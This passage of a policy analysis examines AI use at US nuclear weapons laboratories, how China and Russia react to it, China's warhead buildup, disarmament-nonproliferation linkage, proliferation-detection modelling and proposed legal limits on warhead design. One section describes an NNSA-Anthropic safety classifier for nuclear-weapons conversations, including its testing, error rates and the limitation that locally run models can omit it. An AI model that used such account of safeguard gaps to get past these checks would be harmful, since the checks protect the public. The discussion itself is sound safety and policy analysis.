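Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with ties to the state security ministry, gave the fullest Chinese response to the Manhattan Project comparison two weeks after the Genesis order. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) called the label "little more than a political rallying point". Li argued that the wartime project was secret and concentrated on one breakthrough, whereas AI advances through data, algorithms and talent that no country can monopolise. Li expected Genesis to struggle with cuts to federal research funding,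 an ageing power grid and companies' reluctance to share data.

Li thought the Genesis Mission was aimed at China, although the order names no country. Li saw a contest over science and technology rather than weapons, and the essay mentions weapons of mass destruction only to contrast the Manhattan Project with Genesis. Li wrote it before the Department of Energy published its list of challenges, which promises new weapons systems, so the essay cannot show how Chinese experts reacted to the list.

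Chinese coverage in the summer of 2026, after the list appeared, was still about science. The headline of *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls Genesis the Manhattan Project of the AI era. The article counts the projects that Livermore and Sandia lead, but treats both laboratories as part of a scientific infrastructure that universities could not build alone. It gives most attention to Prometheus, a $60 million project to design, build and run a nuclear reactor with AI. Wang's *美“创世纪计划”首批AI研究资助名单公布* (2026), in China Science Daily, reports the same awards and American scientists' fears that AI would take money from theory and experiments.

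The grants listed in these articles gave little hint of weapons work. According to Wang, applicants could bid on only 21 of the 26 challenges, and the department may have withheld some of the warhead challenges. The articles are good evidence of what educated Chinese readers learn about Genesis, but poor evidence of what the Chinese military thinks of it.

The Chinese foreign ministry has responded to American arguments about AI, though not about the laboratories. On 14 September 2026 its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was asked about American AI executives who had called for slower development. He said that spreading fear, confrontation and unfair competition would only hinder the governance of AI, as reported in Xinhua's *Нагнетание страха лишь помешает эффективному глобальному управлению ИИ* (2026). One of the executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had also urged Washington to curb China's AI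 capabilities, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Russian comments have been just as general. According to *Страшнее ядерной бомбы* (2026), an article in the Russian weekly AiF, President Putin has warned that AI can do harm, including in military affairs. In October 2026 Alexander Sergeev, a physicist who heads the National Centre for Physics and Mathematics in the closed city of Sarov, compared the arrival of AI with the events of 1945. According to *Академик РАН Сергеев сравнил появление ИИ с созданием ядерного оружия* (2026), a local news report by NIA Nizhny Novgorod, Sergeev worried about losing control of AI and about Russia's dependence on others. He said that Russia had only one home-grown model, GigaChat, and that people who relied on Chinese models would start to think "with Chinese brains".

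Moscow and Beijing do complain about American weapons that worry them. Putin presented Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences, and China has objected to those defences for decades. If either government saw AI in the laboratories as a comparable threat, it would probably have complained by now. Their silence about Los Alamos still proves little, because governments don't publish all their fears. Ypsilanti Township fears becoming a target, but no one has shown that foreign governments are that alarmed.

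### Where Chinese experts do see a threat

Chinese specialists have written a good deal about AI and nuclear weapons, but mostly about how countries find, launch and intercept the weapons. American missile defence alarms them most, according to *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Brookings paper by a Chinese arms control scholar. They fear that if a first strike destroyed most of China's missiles, even a modest number of interceptors might stop the few that survived. The paper's discussion of AI concerns the deployment and use of nuclear forces, including the danger that a crisis could escalate by accident.

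The Brookings author also describes the security dilemma without naming it, writing that security experts in both countries are highly sensitive to changes on the other side but "less sensitive to changes within their own countries".

These specialists worry that AI could help the United States find Chinese missiles. China hides some of its missiles by moving them around on trucks, and AI that can search satellite images quickly could make them easier to track. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which argued that AI could cause trouble by making retaliation less certain, even if it didn't destroy a country's ability to retaliate. The report predicted that countries would respond by attacking the other side's sensors, using deception or building more dangerous weapons. It also described some benefits, since better reconnaissance could reassure governments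 that distrust each other, and AI could help inspectors check nuclear facilities.

An analysis of Chinese writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, found similar concerns in later work. Researchers at a Shanghai institute argued in March 2025 that American moves to improve strikes on nuclear forces would lead China to make its missiles more mobile and better at getting through defences. Others worry about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, or false videos of leaders during a crisis. But one Chinese journal article from 2020 argued that conventional drones could not destroy hardened silos, and that the sea is too large for underwater drones to cover.

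These writings show that Chinese experts reason as Jervis would expect. They see an American capability, fear for their retaliatory force and recommend countermeasures. But they are concerned about sensors, interceptors and command systems, not the computers that simulate warheads, so ending the use of o3 at Los Alamos would not affect the capabilities they fear.

The work at the laboratories could still become part of this concern. Precise weapons that arrive quickly can threaten another country's missiles, so if the laboratories used AI to design the ones Williams wants, Chinese planners would have a specific reason to care about the laboratories. Saalman already lists the Genesis Mission and the OpenAI models among the ways AI may be entering US nuclear forces, but places them under stockpile management and security, a milder description than Prager's.

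### AI in other countries' weapons institutes

The reaction may also be muted because rivals' own weapons scientists work with AI. Russia has two main warhead design institutes, VNIIEF in Sarov and VNIITF in Snezhinsk, in the Urals. VNIIEF, the older of the two, opened in 1946 and developed the first Soviet atomic bomb, according to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

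The closest known parallel to Los Alamos comes from VNIITF in Snezhinsk. In the talk *Искусственный интеллект в теоретическом материаловедении*, Dremov explained that computers help materials scientists plan expensive experiments, predict how radiation and heat age a material, and estimate its behaviour in conditions that experiments cannot reach. Dremov noted that AI trained on databases gives quick results without a physical model. Radiation and heat also age the plutonium in a warhead, so this looks very much like the work that Los Alamos said o3 would support. It would therefore be awkward for Russia to complain about o3 and plutonium.

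Sarov's public work on AI is more mixed. VNIIEF's theoretical physics institute and Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, backed a five-day AI school there for more than 100 students and young scientists, according to Atommedia's *В Сарове стартовала I Всероссийская школа НЦФМ по искусственному интеллекту*. HSE, a Russian university, ran a seminar with VNIIEF on high-energy physics and accelerators, where Russian and Chinese scientists discussed ways to acquire data. Both events were educational and don't show what weapons designers do.

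Sergeev's centre also has plans for hardware. Kalyaev (2026), a co-chair of the centre's AI section, reported in the presentation *Искусственный интеллект и большие данные в технических, промышленных, природных и социальных системах* that researchers had made prototype AI chips that withstand radiation. The chips use memristors, which can store a neural network's weights because they remember the current that has passed through them. Such chips could be useful in satellites, reactors or missiles. Each memory bank holds up to 32 kilobits, enough for about 4,000 weights at eight bits each, while the largest language models have many billions. This supports Sergeev's view that Russia is behind.

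Han Wang, a mathematician at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads, helped develop one of the most successful uses of AI in physics. The method, Deep Potential, trains a neural network to predict the forces between atoms. Wang works at the academy's computing institute in Beijing, and his collaborators included researchers at Princeton. In 2020 the team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for simulating more than 100 million atoms on a US Department of Energy machine at Oak Ridge. Chemists around the world use the software. This work shows that the academy has people who understand these methods well, but not that they have applied them to warheads.

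The United States has restricted exports to the academy since 1997, which may have slowed its work, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the academy had obtained advanced American chips at least a dozen times since 2020. It is not publicly known whether the academy also runs a large language model on classified computers, as Los Alamos does. If American officials assume that it must, they are making the same kind of inference that critics fear Chinese officials will make about Los Alamos.

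Russia also has to plan for the nuclear weapons of Britain and France, which are American allies. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment is designing a new warhead and shares information with the American laboratories under a 1958 agreement, so useful AI methods could reach it, though neither government has said that they have. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the AI company Mistral that is also open to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose military division designs French warheads. As with OpenAI's agreement with the American laboratories, Moscow can see that the agreement exists but not what the designers do.

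### Why China is building

China had about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 by 2025, according to American estimates cited by Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment in a review essay in *The Bomb is Back* (2026). Most of that growth came before OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos in spring 2025, so the partnership cannot have caused it. The partnership could still affect what China does next.

The usual explanation, which the Brookings author broadly accepts, is that China is protecting its ability to retaliate against improving American forces. An earlier study, *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024), argues that this does not explain the size and speed of the buildup. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after President Reagan announced a missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting such defences. American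 capabilities have since improved gradually, while China started building three large fields of missile silos at once.

Zhao also argued that missiles that manoeuvre or carry better decoys would counter missile defence as well as silos do, at lower cost. Russia chose new kinds of delivery system instead of silos. Shortly before foreign researchers found China's silos, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were saying that modest improvements were enough. When the news came out, Chinese state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Zhao reasoned that if China had been responding to American weapons, its government would have had every reason to say so.

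Chinese officials later said that they were modernizing for "reliability and safety reasons", and American laboratories describe their own work in similar terms. Zhao doubted that a larger arsenal makes anyone safer.

Zhao's explanation is political. Chinese leaders since Mao have valued nuclear weapons for the prestige they bring, and in 2016 Xi Jinping called them a pillar of China's great-power status. In Zhao's account, Xi expected tension with Washington to grow and believed that a stronger arsenal would make the United States accept China's political system and live peacefully with it. Xi also removed earlier limits on the military, which had long wanted more. Zhao's 2026 essay also cites the influence of China's weapons scientists, who work in great secrecy and whom the state celebrates as model patriots.

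This is strong evidence against the idea that work at American laboratories leads directly to new Chinese silos, but its age weakens it. In 1983 China was too poor to respond to Reagan on a large scale, and Mao had earlier compared an arms race with the superpowers to a beggar competing with a king. China can now afford to react to developments it once had to ignore.

American behaviour still matters in Zhao's account. He wrote that the decline in relations deepened Xi's sense of an existential threat and sped up the buildup, and he advised Washington to avoid unintentionally feeding China's insecurity. If Zhao is right, official talk of dominance and supremacy may do more harm than any calculation on Venado, because Chinese leaders respond to what they think the United States intends. Critics could then press officials to change how they talk, without any loss to the laboratories. But Li's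 dismissal of the Manhattan Project slogan suggests that some Chinese experts already discount this language.

### Would rivals return American restraint?

Zhao's history supports the first half of the officials' reply. The officials say the United States slowed down after the Cold War while China sped up. Large American warhead cuts did not persuade Xi to keep China's arsenal small. A decision by Los Alamos to stop using o3 would be a far smaller gesture, and Beijing could not verify it.

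The same history counts against the second half of Williams's argument, that American strength will discourage rivals. In the 1980s the United States was designing and testing new warheads, yet China deployed few missiles and did not field the neutron bomb it had developed. Deng Xiaoping wanted the money for economic growth and told the military to be patient. China's restraint and its later expansion both resulted mainly from decisions in Beijing. The Chinese record therefore gives as little support to Williams's prediction as to the hope that rivals would copy American restraint.

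Russia may be different, because it has named American missile defence as the reason for particular weapons and so might respond to a particular American warhead too. It also accepted equal limits with the United States for decades, which shows that it will hold back when the other side is bound to do the same. Neither case tests a mutual limit on work inside laboratories, which is the proposal that matters here. Contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists in the 1990s never included such a limit.

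### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each account makes predictions that outsiders could partly check:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are reacting to AI in the American laboratories | Their planning documents or weapons scientists cite Genesis or Venado, and their institutes get more money and computers soon after American announcements | Their programmes keep to plans made before 2025 |
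| Domestic politics and relations with Washington drive China's buildup | It slows when relations improve, even if the American laboratories continue as before | It changes after news of a particular American warhead while relations stay the same |
| Rivals will advance whatever the United States does | They continue through an American pause that they can verify | They slow down or offer limits of their own |

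The number of Chinese warheads will be a poor guide to whether China sees the partnerships as escalation. In 2021 the Pentagon predicted that China would have at least 1,000 by 2030, and Zhao's 2026 essay gives much the same forecast. Going from 600 to 1,000 in five years means adding 80 a year, up from about 67 a year between 2019 and 2025. If China reaches roughly 1,000, the increase can be explained without AI. If it reaches 1,500, AI will be only one of several possible causes, because President Trump's Golden Dome missile defence plan, the order to resume testing and the end of New START all came within about a year of the OpenAI agreement.

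A rival state's reaction would probably appear first in its own laboratories. China might buy more computers for its weapons academy, put a language model on its classified network or prepare to test designs that its scientists had found with AI. American intelligence agencies may already know whether any of this has happened. If they do, officials could strengthen their case for the partnerships by publishing what they know, but evidence that China had acted only after the Venado announcement would support the critics.

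Governments could also ask each other how they see the partnerships. In May 2026, before a meeting between Trump and Xi, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that each country share its analysis of the other's systems, particularly those that use AI, and let the other correct it. China refuses to discuss how many warheads it has, but it could share such an analysis without giving a number. The Chinese analysis would support the critics if it quoted Williams on improving warhead designs, and would count against them if it focused on Golden Dome and left out Venado.

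## Does the work help or hinder efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading?

Russia and China already have nuclear weapons, but most NPT members have promised never to acquire them. The weapons laboratories may affect whether those members keep that promise. Their warhead design work could make other governments less willing to help stop proliferation, but they also build tools that expose secret bomb programmes. The US government wants AI to improve both kinds of work.

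### The linkage argument

Many disarmament advocates argue that when nuclear states fail to disarm, states without nuclear weapons cooperate less in stopping the weapons' spread. Specialists call this the linkage argument. Jeffrey Knopf (2012) compares the reasoning on both sides in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (International Security). One country's weapons may prompt another to seek its own, which Knopf calls a direct link. In an indirect link, governments that resent the nuclear states refuse to help enforce the rules, so a country that wants the bomb faces fewer obstacles. Sceptics reply that regional rivalries drive countries to seek the bomb, whatever the United States does. Some fear that American disarmament could frighten allies into building their own weapons.

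Knopf concluded in *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, the Belfer Center's 2013 summary of the article, that neither side's reasoning covers every case. A country that fears only a neighbour without nuclear weapons has little reason to care about American warheads. But Indian leaders often cite the arsenal of China, an NPT nuclear-weapon state, as the reason India has its own.

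Knopf thinks unfairness is the strongest reason to expect a link. The nuclear states ask others to accept new burdens, such as the Additional Protocol, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider inspection powers. Many governments think the nuclear states have not kept their side of the NPT bargain, and people who feel cheated sometimes refuse to cooperate even when cooperating would benefit them. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, writes that it is hard to find a security regime in which fairness matters more to debates about its future.

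The Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel that advised Congress on nuclear forces, stated in its December 2008 *Interim Report* that foreign cooperation against proliferation "will be affected by what we do in our weapons laboratories". The commission added that American actions might not influence North Korea or Iran, since such countries might want nuclear weapons mainly to offset American conventional forces.

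Ploughshares, a foundation that supports disarmament, urged the commission to make the link a formal finding. In *The Impact of Nuclear Posture on Non-Proliferation*, the foundation quoted the sentences on either side of the caveat about North Korea and Iran but left out the caveat.

### How strong the evidence is

Ploughshares relies mainly on declassified American forecasts. In 1961 intelligence agencies judged that India would not use its nuclear facilities for weapons unless its leaders were convinced that broad disarmament agreements were impossible. They expected Sweden to hold back too if the major powers made progress. In 1965 a committee advising President Johnson doubted that other countries would go without nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race.

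The superpowers kept racing for about two more decades, yet most of the countries on the agencies' lists did not build nuclear weapons. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968, when the American stockpile was near its peak, but India carried out a nuclear explosion in 1974. Ploughshares argues that countries held back because arms control talks kept the promise of disarmament alive. That may be true, but the argument is hard to test because it can explain both why some countries held back and why others did not.

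Using data from 1945 to 2011, *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation* (Kroenig, 2016) found no statistical relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. Arsenal size also did not predict whether states supplied sensitive nuclear technology or how they voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council. The results held when Kroenig measured the arsenal in other ways and looked at parts of the data separately.

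This is good evidence against the idea that a smaller American arsenal by itself means fewer nuclear states. It is weaker evidence against Knopf, who argued that non-nuclear states care less about the number of warheads than about signs that the nuclear states mean to keep them forever. Kroenig's data on Security Council votes come closest to measuring the cooperation Knopf had in mind. But the Council has only 15 members, five of them the nuclear-weapon states, and most governments cooperate in other ways, such as accepting inspections or controlling exports. Hans Kristensen (2021), who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, also argues that countries react more strongly to others' weapons programmes in tense periods like the present.

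A modest effect would be hard to detect because so few countries seek the bomb. Only five of today's nuclear-armed states acquired their weapons after 1963, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Scheinman (2021), a former American envoy on nonproliferation, likewise warns that the sample is very small, and thinks security motives dominate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, the political scientists David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025) count four secret programmes uncovered from 1991 to 2024, two of which began before 1991. If American disarmament had prevented a quarter of new programmes, the expected number over those 34 years would have been 1.5 instead of 2, a difference no statistical test could detect.

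Case studies can pick up smaller changes, though they cannot show what a government would otherwise have done. Thirteen researchers studied how foreign governments responded to President Obama's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which reduced the role of nuclear weapons in American policy. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Scott D. Sagan: What the world thinks of Obama's nuclear policy*, the review influenced many of those governments, but not all. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, disagreed at a 2012 hearing, saying that the Obama administration had sometimes received less cooperation than its predecessors (House Armed Services Committee, *Nonproliferation and Disarmament*, 2013).

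Rademaker also called the American arsenal the most powerful tool against proliferation, because it reassures rich allies that could easily build their own weapons. Research supports part of this claim. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a 2014 collection of studies, report evidence that security guarantees reduce the incentive to build the bomb. But Knopf's project on guarantees found that allies judge them by the quality of their relations with Washington, joint defence work and regular consultation, and pay little attention to the size of the arsenal. Allies who judge guarantees this way are also unlikely to be reassured by a better language model at Los Alamos.

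The research gives fair support to a modest link between disarmament and cooperation, but little support to a link between disarmament and any particular country's decision to build a bomb. The effect of AI must be smaller still. Knopf named Senate ratification of the test ban treaty as an especially strong signal of good faith. By that reasoning, the American mission's description of the norm against testing as an "illusion" probably harmed cooperation more than o3 has.

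The linkage argument also works badly as a threat. New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* observes that a world with more nuclear states would be worse for almost everyone and fatal to disarmament. A government that withholds cooperation to punish Washington therefore makes the disarmament it wants less likely.

### Spotting and tracing nuclear material

The Genesis challenges on threats from abroad show how AI could help against proliferation. The Department of Energy wants AI to spot diverted material by combining satellite images, sensor readings, public sources and government records. The AI would flag unusual patterns in near real time and give analysts the evidence with a confidence score. For example, a shipment of special steel, a new building with a large power supply and a change in a reactor's schedule might mean little separately but could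 together point to a hidden enrichment plant. The department expects monitoring to get harder as more countries build nuclear power stations.

Inspectors focus on fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, because making it usually takes large facilities or releases detectable traces. But a state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. If AI makes design easier, as Allison and Herzog expect, finding fissile material becomes even more important.

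Nuclear material carries marks of how it was made, such as its mix of isotopes, its impurities and the shape of its grains. Specialists trace the material by comparing these marks with known samples. The department wants AI to analyse images and spectra, infer the process that produced the material, and help reconstruct a bomb from its debris. It hopes to replace analysis that now takes several days with quick checks on portable equipment. The main purpose of tracing is to deter governments from passing weapons to terrorists, since they would expect the United States to identify them as the source and retaliate. Tracing would do much less to stop a government that wants a bomb for its own defence.

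The department has described its goals but has not published results showing how well such systems find real weapons programmes. American evidence must also convince other governments, but the United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003 and has kept secret part of its evidence for the alleged Chinese test. A confidence score computed from classified data would be no easier to check. The department promises to share "standardized, auditable insights", which would help if foreign experts could audit them. Software that searches satellite images for hidden factories might also, with changes, search for missiles on trucks, a use Chinese experts already fear.

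### A classifier for nuclear questions

NNSA has also tried to stop commercial AI from helping people build a nuclear weapon. It began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment in April 2024 and later tested a newer version, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The joint work led to a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported its announcement on 21 August 2025.

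NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish questions about weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, written at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff see it. Testing the classifier was harder, because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

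The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. These figures are consistent only if nearly three quarters of the prompts were about weapons, which in a set of 300 would be about 220, leaving about 80 harmless ones. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%.

Real users rarely ask how to build a bomb, so a classifier with a low false-alarm rate can still flag more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. If 100 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, it flagged people who were only discussing the news during a crisis in the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises many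 flagged conversations together, showed that these were harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic's announcement gave no error rates for real use.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Anthropic has not publicly described what NNSA's testers got out of the model, so outsiders can't judge how much danger the classifier removes.

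Khlaaf's argument is less convincing if a model can work out things it has not read. Allison and Herzog note that AI has already produced new proofs and new chemical reaction mechanisms. A model could also help without knowing any secrets, by explaining published physics or guiding an inexperienced engineer through a difficult process. The classifier's larger weakness is that a government running a downloaded model on its own computers can leave it out, although Anthropic offered to share the method with other companies.

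### A race between hiding and finding

In Allison and Herzog's mathematical model, one score, *P*, represents the technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, including AI, 3D printing and simulation software. Another, *D*, represents the technologies that expose such programmes. Detection starts ahead in 2025, with *D* at 50 and *P* at 20. *P* then grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. *D* rises in steps, because governments usually improve monitoring after a crisis, as they did when inspectors discovered the extent of Iraq's programme in 1991.

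The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + *e*^(0.4 × (*P* − *D*)))

The 0.1 means even the best-hidden programme has a 10% chance of discovery. Allison and Herzog assume that states attempt a secret programme once in 20 years on average, as would happen if ten capable states each had a 0.5% chance of starting one in any year. In some runs they let attempts become up to four times as frequent once hiding is much easier than finding. They also modelled a large early investment in detection, which raises *D* by 32 points over six years instead of 9 points over seven and makes the chance of detection respond more sharply to the gap.

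The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years:

| Time for *P* to double at first | Usual detection | Large early investment | Usual detection, more attempts | Large investment, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

With the slowest growth and the usual detection, *P* overtakes *D* after a little over six years. When *P* doubles every seven months, investing in detection achieves little, and Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce the reasons for wanting a bomb.

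Allison and Herzog call the model a heuristic, not a forecast, and its results depend heavily on the numbers they chose. Small differences between the two sides' scores change the outcome sharply. Detectors find 98% of programmes if they lead by 10 points and about 12% if they trail by 10. In the fastest case, the proliferator's score (*P*) approaches 120 while the detectors' score (*D*) never passes 82, so investment in detection had to fail. Allison and Herzog also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in that case. Their formula gives a fall of only about 6%, because a well-hidden programme's chance of escape drops from 90% to 85%.

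The model still helps to separate the effects of laboratory AI. Companies drive most of the growth in *P*, since an AI model trained for science and coding also acquires skills that are useful in weapons work. Taking o3 away from Los Alamos would leave *P* unchanged, but cancelling the Genesis work on detection would slow the growth of *D*. Allison and Herzog find that when *P* is growing quickly, bringing an improvement in detection forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the improvement.

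A laboratory could raise *P* if its own AI leaked. If Los Alamos trains a model on its weapons test data, as it has proposed, the model file will contain some of that information, and a spy might copy it. Khlaaf's reassuring point about Claude would not apply, because this model would have been trained on nuclear secrets.

The linkage argument concerns the number of attempts, which Allison and Herzog treat as independent of American policy. In the middle row, large investment halves the expected number of undetected programmes in a decade, from 0.26 to 0.13. If anger at the nuclear states doubled the number of attempts, it would cancel that gain, though nothing in the research suggests that AI in the laboratories could have so large an effect. But resentment could also weaken detection by leading countries to refuse the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA its wider inspection powers,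 and AI can't analyse samples from sites that inspectors may not enter.

### Detection without warhead design

The United States could keep much of the detection work if it stopped designing warheads. To spot diverted material, analysts need to understand reactors, enrichment plants, satellite images and trade records. The IAEA already applies machine learning to inspections, and the organisation that monitors the test ban uses it to tell earthquakes from explosions. Neither organisation designs weapons, and in the United States the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory does detection research although it is not a warhead design laboratory.

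The classifier and the tracing of bomb debris depend more on weapons knowledge. The classifier requires people who know which questions are dangerous, and the Department of Energy says that its tracing work draws on nuclear test archives and expert staff. The archives already exist, and staff who only maintained the existing stockpile would keep much of the same knowledge. An official could argue that weapons scientists lose their skills unless they design new warheads, but the laboratories can still do the classifier and tracing work even though the last new warhead type entered production in 1988.

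Some critics' positions leave room for separating detection research from weapons work. Stewart Prager objects to new weapons capabilities, but not necessarily to tools for finding other countries' bombs. Tri-Valley CAREs has long campaigned for Livermore to turn from weapons to civilian and environmental research, and a laboratory of that kind could still work on detection. Knopf's proposals, which include ratifying the test ban treaty, would not affect detection research. Nathan Kim's opposition to the Michigan centre is harder to reconcile with this separation, because the centre's computers could be used for both purposes.

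The Department of Energy has described detection, tracing and warhead production as separate Genesis challenges, so Congress could fund some without the others. Separating the computers and data would be harder, because the department plans to run the detection work on existing and planned NNSA systems. The same digitised test archive could also help scientists both identify a foreign bomb and design an American one.

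## Limits that have been proposed and how they could be checked

Congress could fund detection work and refuse to fund new warheads, but somebody would have to check that the laboratories kept the two apart. Hardly anyone has published a plan for such checks. Governments could adopt most proposals about AI and nuclear weapons without changing anything at Los Alamos, because those proposals concern the decision to launch.

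### Proposals about launch decisions

At the Nobel laureates' assembly in July 2026, Kimball recommended that nuclear-armed states commit themselves to human control over any use of nuclear weapons, ideally in a binding agreement. He wanted them to keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority, build automatic stops into command systems and bar AI from selecting targets. They would also regularly report their use of AI in command and control to a standing group of government experts. In September Kimball added independent audits and proposed that military officials make the reports. NNSA is a civilian agency, so those reports would probably leave out its laboratories. His general appeal to stop building additional weapons would affect the laboratories more directly, but it would restrict factories more than designers.

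The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, is just as narrow. In it the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that guarantee this. One clause of the preamble gofurther, saying that any AI developed for use with nuclear weapons should help to reduce risks "in support of nuclear disarmament". A critic could fairly quote this against AI-designed warheads, but Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the preamble gives no instructions.

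The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a Singapore school of international studies, reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. The United States, Britain and France had jointly promised human control in 2022, so they were probably not objecting to the principle. In November a UN committee had approved a broader resolution on military AI by 166 votes to five, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Since no nuclear-armed state voted for a resolution about launch systems, these states are unlikely to be more willing to support one about their warhead designers.

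On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This firm promise covers only launch decisions. They also stressed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, which might in principle cover warhead design, but neither government said what would count as imprudent.

Even states that have renounced nuclear weapons tend to raise AI as a question of human control over the weapons. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the prohibition treaty ended a conference by calling for human control over nuclear weapons because of the risks of AI, according to *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), a report in the Mexican newspaper Periódico Zócalo.

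The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February meeting at which more than 60 specialists sorted the uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight groups. They thought that weapons research might be among the less risky uses and that support for leaders' decisions could be extremely dangerous. This ranking is sensible if the danger is an accident, because engineers have years to find a mistake in a warhead design, while a president may have minutes to question a false warning. But Stewart Prager's main fear is that AI will work well and rivals will respond. The argument for human control doesn't address that fear, so anyone who wants to limit the laboratories' use of AI has to argue for the limits as arms control.

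### Two American limits on design

The United States has twice restricted what its warhead designers could work on, and neither limit mentioned computers.

Representatives John Spratt and Elizabeth Furse secured a ban in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1994 on research and development that "could lead to the production" of a new nuclear weapon below five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Supporters feared that leaders would be more willing to use small weapons. Congress exempted work on low-yield test devices, on the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and to address proliferation. The ban also did not cover weapons already in production, so the United States kept its existing low-yield bombs.

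The ban on low-yield weapons work covered even the earliest studies. Linton Brooks, who led NNSA when the Bush administration sought repeal in 2003, argued that it discouraged research because scientists could not tell where an idea might lead. His complaint is also evidence that the ban worked, since it kept designers away from work that might have violated it. The House wanted to allow early studies but still forbid engineering development. The final law repealed the ban but barred NNSA from beginning engineering development of a low-yield weapon unless Congress specifically approved it. In 2018 Congress approved the W76-2, an existing submarine missile warhead modified to yield about five kilotons.

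The phrase "could lead to" would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. If o3 helps improve a code that predicts how plutonium behaves, the improved code could lead to almost any weapon. Depending on how strictly lawyers read the phrase, it would stop most AI work at the laboratories or none of it. The 2003 rule is easier to apply because it applies to engineering development, which has a formal starting date.

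The other limit is in President Obama's Nuclear Posture Review of April 2010, which stated that the United States would not develop new nuclear warheads. Life extensions would use only nuclear components based on previously tested designs and would not "support new military missions or provide for new military capabilities". The policy was to favour refurbished or reused components, and replacing them with new ones required the president's authorisation and Congress's approval.

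Because this was a policy and not a law, it bound the laboratories only through the president's authority over NNSA. Its terms were also open to dispute. The B61-12 bomb received a tail kit that steers it. Critics such as Hans Kristensen argued that this was a new capability, since a more accurate bomb could destroy targets that used to need a larger explosion, but officials said the bomb's mission had not changed. In 2013 NNSA planned warheads that would combine nuclear components from different weapons, and it still called this life extension. In 2015 Congress ordered the agency to keep exercising all the skills it needs to design and produce warheads.

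The pledge lasted less than eight years. President Trump dropped it in his 2018 review and called for the W76-2, and the W93 followed in 2020. President Biden did not restore the pledge in his 2022 review. If it were still in force, it would permit the study of plutonium ageing that Los Alamos described and rule out the additional weapons that Williams wants. That is close to the line that Prager draws, but a president could drop the pledge again.

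### Money, reports and contracts

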